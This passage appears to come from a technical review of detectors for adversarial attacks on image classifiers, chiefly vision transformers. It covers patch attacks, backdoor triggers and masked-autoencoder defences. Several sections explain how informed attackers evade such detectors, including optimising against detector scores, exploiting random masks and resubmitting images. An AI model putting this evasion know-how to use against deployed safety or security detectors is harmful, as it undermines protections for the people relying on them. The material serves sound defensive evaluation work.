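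The attacks left a trace despite the low AUC. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the version that reconstructs phases on perturbations of different sizes. Its AUC for attacks from the two combined models was 0.574 after training with a limit of 8/255, but 0.872 after training with 2/255. Part of the failure therefore came from training the detector on the wrong kind of perturbation. ViTGuard avoids that problem by training on clean images, but Sun and colleagues' transfer attacks used only ordinary substitute models. Tsai and colleagues generated attacks on both ordinary and robust models, but the detection results for DRAM do not separate the two. An attack from a robust substitute would be a useful next test for both detectors, because it requires no access to the target classifier and is likely to look less like noise.

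## Adversarial patches and other local changes

An attacker can also change one small region of an image by any amount and leave the rest untouched, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. People can usually see such an adversarial patch, but detection by reconstruction can still fail, because a random mask may not cover the patch and averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image gives it very little weight.

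### How one image patch can take most of the attention

Vision transformers withstand many whole-image attacks better than convolutional networks of similar size. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, confirmed this for PGD, CW and AutoAttack, and found that a weak PGD attack barely changed the attention maps of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They then confined the attack to a single image patch, the unit that attention operates on.

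The softmax in the attention formula makes this effective. If a token gives all 197 tokens the same score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}$, each receives a weight of about 0.5%. If the score of one token is higher than the others by $s$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 196},$$

which is 43% for $s = 5$ and 94% for $s = 8$. A key vector that matches many queries can therefore attract attention from all over the image. The altered image patch then contributes its own value vector to all those tokens, including the CLS token, and later layers build on the result. A limit of a few brightness levels restricts how far an attacker can move the key, but an adversarial patch has no such limit.

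Patch-Fool chooses an image patch that already receives a lot of attention and changes its pixels to increase both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives. Attention-Fool is similar, but Sun and colleagues explain that it works on the attention scores before the softmax, whereas Patch-Fool uses the attention weights after the softmax.

With one image patch altered (0.5% of the picture), DeiT-S was 16.31 percentage points less accurate than the convolutional network ResNet-50. It was 3.38 points more accurate on clean images and 18.70 points more accurate under a weak PGD attack. Fu and colleagues also tried changing fewer pixels within the patch or limiting the size of the change. Both restrictions affected whether transformers or convolutional networks were more vulnerable.

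Adversarial patches designed for other models can be nearly harmless to a vision transformer. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted ten patches computed on convolutional networks onto ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy fell from 76.08% to 29.78% for ResNet-18, one of the networks used to compute the patches, but only from 85.10% to 82.68% for ViT-B/16. Attacks computed on the transformer itself do far more damage. In the ViTGuard experiments, changing four of 196 image patches lowered ViT-16's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 85.03% to 15.09% with Patch-Fool and 13.28% with Attention-Fool.

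### Which masks hide an adversarial patch

The 6% chance that a random half mask misses all four attacked image patches comes from the product

$$\frac{98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96 \cdot 95}{196 \cdot 195 \cdot 194 \cdot 193} \approx 0.061.$$

The table gives the full distribution for this masking ratio and for the 75% that He and colleagues used to train encoders.

| Attacked image patches hidden | Mask hides 50% | Mask hides 75% |
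|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| One | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Two | 37.9% | 21.2% |
| Three | 25.0% | 42.6% |
| All four | 6.1% | 31.3% |

Using two complementary half masks ensures that every attacked image patch is reconstructed, but all four are hidden in the same pass only 12% of the time. In the other 88%, each pass leaves part of the attack visible, and the autoencoder can use that part to predict the rest. The same figures apply to an attack on one 32-pixel patch of ViT-32.

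Random masks work much worse against a larger adversarial patch. A 50-by-50-pixel square, about 5% of the image, overlaps at least 16 image patches. A random mask that covers 75% of the image hides all 16 in 0.8% of cases, and one that covers half does so in fewer than one case in 100,000. Part of the attack will therefore nearly always be left unmasked, and the autoencoder may continue the attack's pattern into the hidden parts.

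Square masks would avoid this. A block of seven by seven image patches covers a quarter of the image, and 16 overlapping blocks are enough for at least one to completely hide any 50-pixel square. Sun and colleagues measured 2.4 milliseconds per pass for their autoencoder, so 16 passes would take about 38 milliseconds. But large square holes are harder to fill in on clean images, so clean residuals would be larger.

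### How much weight the attacked region gets

Even when the masks cover every image patch, four of the 196 patches carry only 2% of the weight in an image's score, which is its mean error. This helps explain pixel error's AUC of 0.6678 for Patch-Fool on Tiny-ImageNet. If the scores of clean and attacked images are normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC means attacked images score about 0.61 standard deviations higher on average. If the whole increase came from the four attacked patches, their average error must have risen 49 times as much, or by about 30 standard deviations of the clean score.

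The maximum error avoids this dilution but depends on the patch of each clean image that is hardest to reconstruct. If the errors of the 196 image patches were independent, an FPR of 1% per image would require a threshold that only about one in 19,500 clean image patches exceeds. An adversarial patch that raises the error in a smooth region to the level of ordinary dense texture would stay below this threshold.

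The mean of the four largest errors would suit Patch-Fool, which picks image patches by the attention they receive and may scatter them across the picture. A sticker covers one connected area, so it would make more sense to average the errors within each block of neighbouring image patches and take the highest average. This would reduce the effect of an isolated patch that is hard to reconstruct, without diluting the errors from a sticker that fills the block. Both scores require a guess about the size of the attack.

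### ViTGuard with two passes

ViTGuard compares the classifier's responses to the image and to its reconstruction instead of averaging pixel errors. Sun and colleagues tested it on both attacks with two passes of the autoencoder. The attacks changed four image patches for ViT-16 and one for ViT-32, each about 2% of the image in total. The table gives the AUC of the attention distance and the CLS distance, and the combined detector's TPR for Patch-Fool at an FPR of 1%.

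| Dataset and classifier | Patch-Fool, attention | Patch-Fool, CLS | Attention-Fool, attention | Attention-Fool, CLS | TPR, Patch-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-16 | 0.9997 | 0.9940 | 0.9998 | 0.9954 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-32 | 0.9981 | 0.9976 | 0.9970 | 0.9974 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-16 | 0.9998 | 0.9904 | 0.9994 | 0.9895 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-32 | 0.9976 | 0.9961 | 0.9955 | 0.9952 | 98.6% |
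| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-16 | 0.9941 | 0.7795 | 0.9920 | 0.7574 | 93.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-32 | 0.9307 | 0.8846 | 0.9246 | 0.8773 | 71.8% |

On the CIFAR datasets, ViTGuard detects nearly every successful attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the CLS distance is much weaker, probably because the detector used an early layer there. After two layers, the attack has already redirected attention, but its effect on the CLS token's state has had few layers to build up. The weak distance also makes the combined detector somewhat worse, because it accounts for some of the permitted false alarms and adds few detections.

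With ViT-32 on Tiny-ImageNet, the detector misses 28% of successful Patch-Fool images at an FPR of 1%, and 16% at an FPR of 5%. Patch-Fool lowered this classifier's accuracy by 64 percentage points, so at the 1% FPR about 18% of all test images fool the classifier and go undetected, compared with about 5% for ViT-16. The older method that compares output probabilities after GAN reconstruction did better on ViT-32, with AUCs of 0.9670 for Patch-Fool and 0.9688 for Attention-Fool.

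Sun and colleagues also compared ViTGuard with ARMRO, a defence for vision transformers that finds image patches with unusually high attention in the middle layers and replaces them with the image's average colour. They set ARMRO to replace the five highest-scoring patches. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report "fooling rates" below 1% for ViTGuard and between 3.9% and 9.8% for ARMRO.

These rates measure different things. ViTGuard's is the share of attacked images that it fails to flag. ARMRO has to recover the correct label, so its rate should be the share that the classifier still gets wrong after the replacement. (The paper defines it as the share classified correctly, which must be a slip if a lower rate is better.) ARMRO could remove the attack and still fail because the replacement covered part of the object. A fairer comparison would count an attack as detected whenever ARMRO's replacement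 changes the label, and would measure how often this happens on clean images. The test favoured ARMRO in one respect, since replacing five image patches is almost exactly right for an attack on four.

### Locating the region and filling it in

The reconstruction errors for individual image patches form a map, 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel image, that can show where an attack is. A system can then mask the whole region in one pass instead of relying on random masks to cover it.

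Maps of this kind predate masked autoencoders. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) subtracted a denoised copy from each CIFAR-10 image and trained a small network to detect attacks from the residual. Averaged over 200 attacked images, the residual was concentrated in the adversarial patch. Clean images also had large residuals, mostly near the centre, where photographs tend to have more edges. A threshold that varies with position could account for this.

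Their results also show how detection depends on the strength of the local change. The attack uses PGD restricted to a small rectangle of the image and targets a convolutional classifier.

| Limit on the change | Attack success | AUC | FPR at a TPR of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.89% | 0.9338 | 25.75% |
| 16/255 | 25.55% | 0.9820 | 6.67% |
| 64/255 | 62.77% | 0.9995 | 0.03% |
| None | 82.21% | 0.9999 | 0.00% |

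Fainter adversarial patches are harder to detect but also fool the classifier less often. Detection is high on average but varies widely with the patch's position. Arvinte and colleagues found that, with one detector setting, only 8% of images were safe from an attacker who knew nothing about the detector but tried many positions for an unlimited patch. A stricter setting protected about half the images but raised the FPR to 17%.

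#### Masked autoencoders against backdoor triggers

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023; a different group from ViTGuard's) uses a masked autoencoder to find backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone adds images with a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to the training data so that the classifier learns to give any image with that trigger a chosen label. An adversarial patch instead exploits weaknesses in a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Triggers and patches are both local and usually unrelated to the image around them, so the same search could work for either.

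The method, called BDMAE, applies many random masks that each hide 75% of the image, and builds two maps. One measures how much each region differs from its reconstruction, using an index of structural similarity instead of squared error. The other uses only the classifier's labels. With $K$ masks, the score of image patch $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{kj}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_k \ne \hat y],$$

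where $m_{kj}$ is 1 if mask $k$ hides the patch, $\hat y$ is the label of the original image and $\hat y_k$ the label after reconstruction. An image patch scores highly if hiding it often goes with a change of label.

*Mask and Restore* reports that the label map works better for small triggers and the similarity map for large ones. The coverage calculation explains the result for small triggers. If the label changes only when a mask hides the entire trigger, the expected scores with many masks are as follows.

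| Image patches in the trigger | Score inside the trigger | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

For a trigger of 16 image patches, almost no mask changes the label, so the map carries little information. Even for small triggers, the scores outside the trigger are fairly high, because a mask that hides the trigger also hides most of the image. *Mask and Restore* therefore adds a refinement step that assumes the trigger is a connected region. This step builds new masks from high-scoring image patches and their neighbours to sharpen the map. The system then fills in the suspicious regions and classifies the result.

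On 500 CIFAR-10 images, BDMAE lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks from 99.0% to 0.9%, compared with 16.2% for one version of the diffusion purifier DiffPure. BDMAE needs neither the classifier's weights nor examples of triggers. These results do not measure detection, since the method cleans every image without flagging any. A change in the predicted label after cleaning could be used to flag an image, but the FPR of that test would need to be measured separately.

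#### Learning to recognise the edges

Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, instead train a network on attacked images whose altered regions are known. One part of the network finds the edges and area of the adversarial patch, and another fills it in. To do so, it rescales values $v$ in the located region to match the surrounding ring:

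$$v' = \frac{v-\mu_{\text{region}}}{\sigma_{\text{region}}}\,\sigma_{\text{ring}} + \mu_{\text{ring}}.$$

If the region has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the ring has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 0.95 in the region becomes 0.45. Further layers then restore the detail. Using only the nearby ring keeps distant background colours out of the repair.

Chen and Wei tested the system with ResNet-50 on photographs of traffic signs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after repair for adversarial patches that cover 2% or 5% of the image.

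| Attack | 2%, no defence | 2%, repaired | 5%, no defence | 5%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 68.88% | 93.38% | 2.38% | 91.25% |
| LaVAN | 70.13% | 92.13% | 2.63% | 89.13% |
| Realistic stickers | 46.07% | 90.63% | 29.50% | 83.88% |

Accuracy on clean signs fell only from 97.37% to 95.50%, but the system had trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. Chen and Wei say it helps much less when an adversarial patch has smooth edges or a shape unlike those in the training set. A masked autoencoder trained on clean images does not depend on familiar patch shapes, although BDMAE's refinement step assumes a connected region. Traffic signs are also unusually easy to repair, because there are only 43 classes, each with a standard design.

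### Detectors without reconstruction

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, look for unusual tokens inside the transformer. They observed that tokens from an adversarial patch have higher entropy than others, meaning that their values are spread more evenly once a softmax has turned them into probabilities. The detector compares each token's distribution $p$ with the average $q$ for the same position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

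$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The defence then applies random transformations to the most unusual tokens, for example shrinking their values, and lets the classifier continue.

This defence needs much less computation than reconstruction and no training. On ImageNet, an adversarial patch of 40 by 40 pixels lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. On clean images, accuracy with the defence was 80.1%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no TPR or FPR, and the small loss of accuracy on clean images does not imply few false alarms, because a classifier can often still label an image correctly without a handful of its tokens.

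It is also unclear how much of the attack the defence removes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues aim to transform at least half of the adversarial patch and use a minimum of two to eight tokens. But two tokens cover at most 512 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40-by-40-pixel patch. Either the detector selects more tokens than the minimum, or transforming about a third of the patch is enough.

Three of the four published sets of results for attacks with several adversarial patches are identical, digit for digit, to those for a different attack with a single patch, including the accuracy without a defence. One top-5 accuracy is reported as 100.3%, which is impossible. The results for several patches are therefore poor evidence until someone reproduces them.

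In the published algorithm, STRAP-ViT scores the tokens before the first attention layer. At that point a token depends only on its own pixels and position, so the score cannot measure whether an image patch fits its surroundings. A masked autoencoder can measure this fit, which should help detect a sticker whose texture is ordinary but out of place. STRAP-ViT has the advantage that a large adversarial patch cannot escape detection by making neighbouring image patches predictable from one another.

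Kumar and Agarwal tested how well detectors recognise adversarial patches that were not in their training data. They trained standard classifiers to separate clean from altered images, using features from either VGG16, a convolutional network, or a vision transformer. When training and test images contained the same adversarial patch, the best combination used VGG16 and was about 99% accurate. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination used the vision transformer, and average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO (a collection of photographs of everyday scenes) and 76.9% on ImageNet.

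Average accuracy for the vision transformer ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. Adding ordinary image noise at test time lowered accuracy by another five to six percentage points. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and altered images, random guessing would score 50%, and an accuracy of 77% would mean that the error rates on the two groups add up to 46 percentage points, which is far too high for a service where attacks are rare.

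These results support training on clean images alone, which avoids fitting the detector to one adversarial patch. They don't show that a masked autoencoder would do better on the same data. The ten patches rarely fool a vision transformer, so ViTGuard, which responds to changes in the classifier's behaviour, might reasonably not flag many of them. A fair comparison would report successful and failed attacks separately.

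### Natural-looking, large and printed adversarial patches

Chen and Wei's tests with realistic stickers are the best evidence here on adversarial patches that look natural. The attacker chooses an existing sticker, rather than computing a pattern, and searches for a position where it misleads the classifier. With patches covering 5% of the image, four older defences kept accuracy at 54% to 70% against stickers and 80% to 84% against the computed Adversarial Patch. Chen and Wei's own system also did worst on stickers. All these tests used convolutional networks, so they give only a rough idea of the risk to vision transformers.

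A masked autoencoder may help detect an adversarial patch even if the patch looks natural. A cartoon flower on a stop sign, for example, is hard to predict from the surrounding red. A patch that blends into its background is a greater problem, because the autoencoder may predict it well. The patches in ViTGuard's tests cover only about 2% of the image, while STRAP-ViT's tests include squares up to 50 pixels wide, which cover 5%. It is unclear whether ViTGuard's two half masks would work against these larger squares, and the coverage calculation gives reason for doubt.

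Patch-Fool computes a new pattern for each image and aligns it exactly with the transformer's grid. An attacker using a printed sticker cannot control where the grid falls, and a misaligned 16-pixel square can overlap four image patches. The printed pattern must also work at different distances, angles and light levels, so an attacker typically optimises it over many positions and sizes. The camera blurs fine detail, which may lower the reconstruction error. Sun and colleagues, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, and Kumar and Agarwal altered image files directly, so their results do not measure these effects.

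Harmless stickers, captions and logos can be mistaken for attacks. A parking permit on a windscreen is no easier to predict from its surroundings than an adversarial patch. ViTGuard should make fewer of these mistakes when the classifier ignores the sticker, since removing it then barely changes the classifier's response. But harmless text can determine the correct label. If a mask hides the "3" on a 30 km/h sign, the autoencoder may fill in an "8", and the classifier's response will change.

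None of these three groups reports a false positive rate for images with harmless stickers or text. A researcher could easily measure it by pasting ordinary stickers, printed words and squares of random noise onto clean images, matching the adversarial patches in size and contrast, and keeping only the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the detector flags these almost as often as real attacks, it is detecting foreign objects in general, and it would raise many false alarms in a city where stickers on road signs are common.

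## Attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates for DRAM and ViTGuard come from attacks computed as if the target classifier had no detector. Such an attack searches for a wrong label, and the score that the resulting image gets from the detector is a by-product. An informed attacker, whom the literature calls adaptive, searches for an image that also keeps the score low. Take a clean image $x$ of class $c$, a classifier $f$, a score $S$ and a threshold $\tau$. The system is secure for $x$ within the limit $\epsilon$ only if no image $z$ satisfies all of

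$$\|z-x\|\le\epsilon,\qquad f(z)\neq c,\qquad S(z)\le\tau.$$

Ordinary attacks produce a few images near $x$ without regard to the third condition. Even if the detector has a TPR of 100% on those images, other images near $x$ may satisfy all three conditions.

MagNet stopped the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, but Carlini and Wagner defeated it with an attack that took its design into account (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, 2017). *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports that small perturbations also defeat reconstruction-based detectors of AI-generated images. An attacker has to raise the reconstruction error to fool those detectors, but has to keep it low to evade masked-patch detection.

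Developers usually test a detector against informed attackers by attacking it themselves, with an objective that rewards both a wrong label from the classifier and a low score from the detector. A weight sets the balance between the two. The relevant result is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier and escape detection, at the weight that makes this share largest.

### The attack on the capsule detector

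Qin and colleagues ran this test on their capsule network and on the two convolutional networks they had built for comparison. They tuned the weight for each network and dataset to find the worst case. The table shows results for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success, at an FPR of 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Network and source of the reconstruction | Ordinary PGD: fools classifier | Ordinary PGD: also escapes | Informed PGD: fools classifier | Informed PGD: also escapes |
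|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule, predicted class | 99% | 0% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, predicted class | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, whole layer | 100% | 0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule, predicted class | 87% | 51% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | Capsule, predicted class | 99% | 68% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

On MNIST, the informed attack fools the capsule network less often than ordinary PGD does, but the share of images that get past both the classifier and the detector rises from 0% to 37.9%. Tests with ordinary PGD also don't show how much the three detectors differ, because all three catch every image.

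Tests with ordinary attacks can rank detectors in the wrong order. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the convolutional network that reconstructs from the predicted class did much better than the one that uses its whole layer, but it did worse under the informed attack.

Qin and colleagues argue that some undetected images should not count as failures. Many of the images the capsule network missed had come to look like the wrong class, so a person might mislabel them too. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks could turn an ankle boot into a sandal or a sneaker but seldom into anything else. This is a fair objection to the raw rates, but they concede that some undetected images still looked like the original class, and they give examples rather than a count.

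### DRAM's test

Tsai and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on attacked images, using an objective that also kept the masked autoencoder's loss low. As they raised the weight on that loss from 0 to 6, both classifiers labelled more of the attacked images correctly. They conclude that an attacker can hardly fool both the classifier and the autoencoder at once, and that DRAM is therefore robust to informed attacks.

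The conclusion does not follow from the measurement. Tsai and colleagues report classification accuracy under these attacks but no true positive rate, so it is unclear how many of the images that still fooled the classifier would have been detected. For the capsule network, the attack's success rate also fell, but undetected images rose sharply. The same could be true of DRAM without any difference in the published figures.

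The repair results are also less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. Tsai and colleagues state that accuracy after repair is highest when the weight is zero, as in the ordinary attack. An attacker who accounts for the autoencoder therefore seems to give up some success against the bare classifier in exchange for making repair less effective.

The test uses one type of attack, and the paper doesn't give the attack's perturbation limit or number of steps. A weak attack would produce the same pattern, because an optimiser with too few steps does worse with two goals than with one. The attack's objective also targets the autoencoder's loss, whereas DRAM detects attacks with a two-sample test on a set of losses.

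### ViTGuard's test

Sun and colleagues tested evasion of ViTGuard by adapting the CW attack to also keep the attention distance and the CLS distance small. They assumed that the attacker knows the weights of both the classifier and the autoencoder. Without a detector, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With ViTGuard at a false positive rate of 1%, the rates fell to 24.3% and 11.6%.

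Dividing the rate with detection by the rate without it gives the share of successful attacks that the detector missed. The last column of the table gives the same share for the ordinary CW attack on ViT-16. The paper doesn't state whether the informed attack targeted ViT-16 or ViT-32, so the comparison between the two attacks is approximate.

| Dataset | FPR | Informed attack: fools classifier and escapes | Successful informed attacks missed | Successful ordinary CW attacks missed |
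|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 24.3% | 44% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 6.7% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 11.6% | 27% | 13.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 5.6% | 13% | 3.6% |

Sun and colleagues write that the informed attacks fail to compromise ViTGuard, but on CIFAR-100 nearly one attacked image in four gets through at an FPR of 1%, and the TPR on successful attacks drops from 93.5% to about 56%. Allowing a higher FPR improves detection considerably.

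The 11.6% result on Tiny-ImageNet cannot be the worst case for attacks of every permitted kind, because less informed attackers did better. At the same FPR, the transfer attack SGM got past both the classifier and the detector on about 29% of test images with ViT-16 and 41% with ViT-32, and an attacker who knows everything can still choose SGM. SGM may have done better partly because its limit allows a much larger L2 change than CW typically makes.

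The informed attack also fooled the bare classifier on only about half the images, whereas ordinary CW fools it on nearly all. The test made the attacker's task harder than necessary, because the objective penalised the distances at all 12 layers and ViTGuard uses the distance at only one. Some loss would have been inevitable anyway, since the attack had two goals. Sun and colleagues ran their ordinary CW attack for 30 steps and mention no larger number for the informed version, whereas Qin and colleagues ran CW for 1,000 steps.

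In its favour, the test tried a wide range of weights and kept those that evaded detection most often. But it tuned the weight for each distance separately, then attacked the combined detector. It covers only one type of attack, on two of the three datasets, and includes no adversarial patches, so we don't know whether ViTGuard would still detect Patch-Fool well if the attacker knew about the detector.

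### Random masks

ViTGuard and DRAM both hide image patches at random, so even an attacker who knows the whole system cannot know which patches they will hide. Sun and colleagues call this a further obstacle, because the attacker has to optimise against a reconstruction that changes between runs.

This can be a real protection. The attacker must commit to an image before the detector draws its mask, and an image that escapes under one mask may not escape under another. The relevant quantity is the probability of evasion over masks $m$,

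$$q(z) = P_m\big[f(z)\neq c \ \text{ and } \ S_m(z)\le\tau\big],$$

and the worst case is the image $z$ within the limit that makes $q$ largest.

But randomness can also make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one altered image always escapes detection under a particular mask but under only 5% of the others, while a second escapes under 60% of all masks. A tester who fits the attack to a single mask may find only the first image, and then measure about 5% evasion on fresh masks. The true figure is 60%, but the second image is harder to find and would take a more careful search.

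Sun and colleagues do not report averaging their attack over masks, and Tsai and colleagues do not discuss the randomness of theirs. Neither test can therefore show whether the detector protected the model or the attack's search failed. A developer could find out by running the attack twice, once with a fixed, disclosed mask and once with a secret one. If evasion is high with the known mask and low with the secret one, the detector's security depends mostly on the randomness. In that case, the secret-mask test needs an attack strong enough that more computation no longer improves it.

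Randomizing the masks also makes the score only partly unpredictable. Two random masks that each hide 98 of 196 image patches have on average 49 hidden patches in common, so their scores for the same image are related. Averaging the score over multiple masks improves detection of ordinary attacks but also makes the score more predictable.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If an image evades detection with 10% of masks and the service draws a new mask each time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The operator would probably see several alarms from the failed attempts, but these help only if someone acts on them.

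### What a strong detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge a detection claim without attacking the detector. Tramèr proves that, with unlimited computation, anyone who has a detector that withstands all attacks within distance $\epsilon$ could build a classifier that withstands all attacks within $\epsilon/2$.

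The proof treats the target classifier and its detector as one system that either outputs a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure, since otherwise a system that rejects everything would count as robust on every image.

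The new classifier handles an incoming image $z$ as follows.

1. Run the system on $z$. If it outputs a label, return that label.
2. If the system rejects $z$, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to obtain $z$. If the system accepts $z$, the label is correct, because $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $z$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. The search may return some other image $z'$, but

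$$d(x,z')\le d(x,z)+d(z,z')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so $z'$ is also close enough to $x$ for its label to be correct. The distance halves because the attacker's change and the search each use up half of it. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If distance is the number of altered image patches, a detector that withstands any change to four patches implies that a classifier exists that withstands any change to two.

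#### The role of computation

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to four brightness levels in either direction, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates. For a neural network, no efficient method is sure to find a candidate that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a fast, robust detector exists while every equally robust classifier is too slow to use.

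The new classifier needs no training images beyond those the detector used, so the detector has no advantage in data. Tramèr points to growing evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and adds that nobody knew how to turn vast amounts of computation into robustness. On that view, a detection claim should be as surprising as the classification claim it implies. This conclusion rests on a judgement about the state of research, and a method that gained robustness from heavy computation at test time would weaken it.

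Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later evaluations broke many of these detectors completely. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 therefore implied a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, about 11 percentage points above the best one.

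#### Applying the test to ViTGuard and DRAM

ViTGuard's results for ViT-16 on CIFAR-10 allow a similar check. Among the attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, the most successful got past both the classifier and the detector on about 8% of test images at an FPR of 1%. If each attack succeeded on different images, the attacks together would have succeeded on about 12%. Subtracting 8 to 12 points from the clean accuracy of 95.4%, and up to one more point for false alarms, leaves an accuracy of 82% to 87%.

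If no stronger attack existed, the construction would yield a classifier with that accuracy at a limit of 0.015, slightly below 4/255. This exceeds the 79% that Tramèr cites, though the comparison isn't exact because ViT-16 was pretrained on a much larger set of photographs and the best classifiers may have improved since 2021. Still, it seems more likely that a stronger attack exists and would lower ViTGuard's figures than that robust classification has advanced unnoticed. Sun and colleagues also left CIFAR-10 out of their informed test.

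DRAM's implied claim is much weaker. At a false positive rate of 0.2, it wrongly flags a fifth of clean images as adversarial, and the theorem counts these as errors.

The theorem concerns only claims about every possible attack within the limit, so it doesn't cast doubt on a detection rate for a named attack. For example, ViTGuard can catch 99.9% of PGD images on Tiny-ImageNet, and that result implies nothing about classifiers.

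Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image whose label would change somewhere within $\epsilon/2$. Checking for such a change again requires an impractical search, and rejecting these images can lower clean accuracy. If the classifier had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, the guarantee at 8/255 would cover 79% of images, and the system might reject or mislabel the other 21% even when they are clean.

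### Training a detector to withstand attack

Robust classifiers usually train on attacked images. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to detecting defects in products and abnormalities in medical scans. Training only on normal images doesn't prepare a detector for attacks that disguise abnormal ones, so they create artificial anomalies by distorting a small area of the main object in a normal image. They then train a vision transformer to score every image patch, using the normal images, the artificial anomalies and attacked versions of both.

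The tests use PGD with 1,000 steps and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The attack lowers the scores of abnormal images and raises those of normal ones, so a successful attack can push the AUC far below 0.5. The table gives averages over eight datasets. ReContrast relies on the same assumption about reconstruction as DRAM.

| Detector | Training | AUC, no attack | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReContrast | Normal images | 0.939 | 0.043 |
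| GLASS | Normal images and artificial anomalies | 0.981 | 0.074 |
| RODEO | Includes attacked images | 0.715 | 0.209 |
| PatchGuard | Includes attacked images | 0.893 | 0.741 |

An AUC of 0.043 means the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Adding attacked images to the training data of older detectors did not prevent this. After such training, GLASS had an AUC of 0.267 under attack on MVTec AD, compared with 0.711 for PatchGuard.

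PatchGuard's training also rewards the transformer for spreading its attention over more image patches. Without this reward, its AUC on MVTec AD was 0.607 under attack, while its AUC without attack was about one point higher than with the reward. Nafez and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, but they derive an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. A higher upper bound doesn't show that the attacker needs a larger perturbation, so the experiment is the better evidence.

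PatchGuard's evaluation is more thorough than those of DRAM and ViTGuard. Its AUC on MVTec AD stayed between 0.692 and 0.748 across six attacks, including AutoAttack and two designed for models that label individual pixels. It also uses no random masks that could disrupt the attacker's search.

The developers ran these tests themselves, using images of defects and tumours rather than images altered to fool a classifier. PatchGuard loses the advantage of training on clean images alone, and when there is no attack it ranks images less accurately than most competitors. Its robustness is also limited in absolute terms. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.741 corresponds to a TPR of only about 8% at an FPR of 1%.
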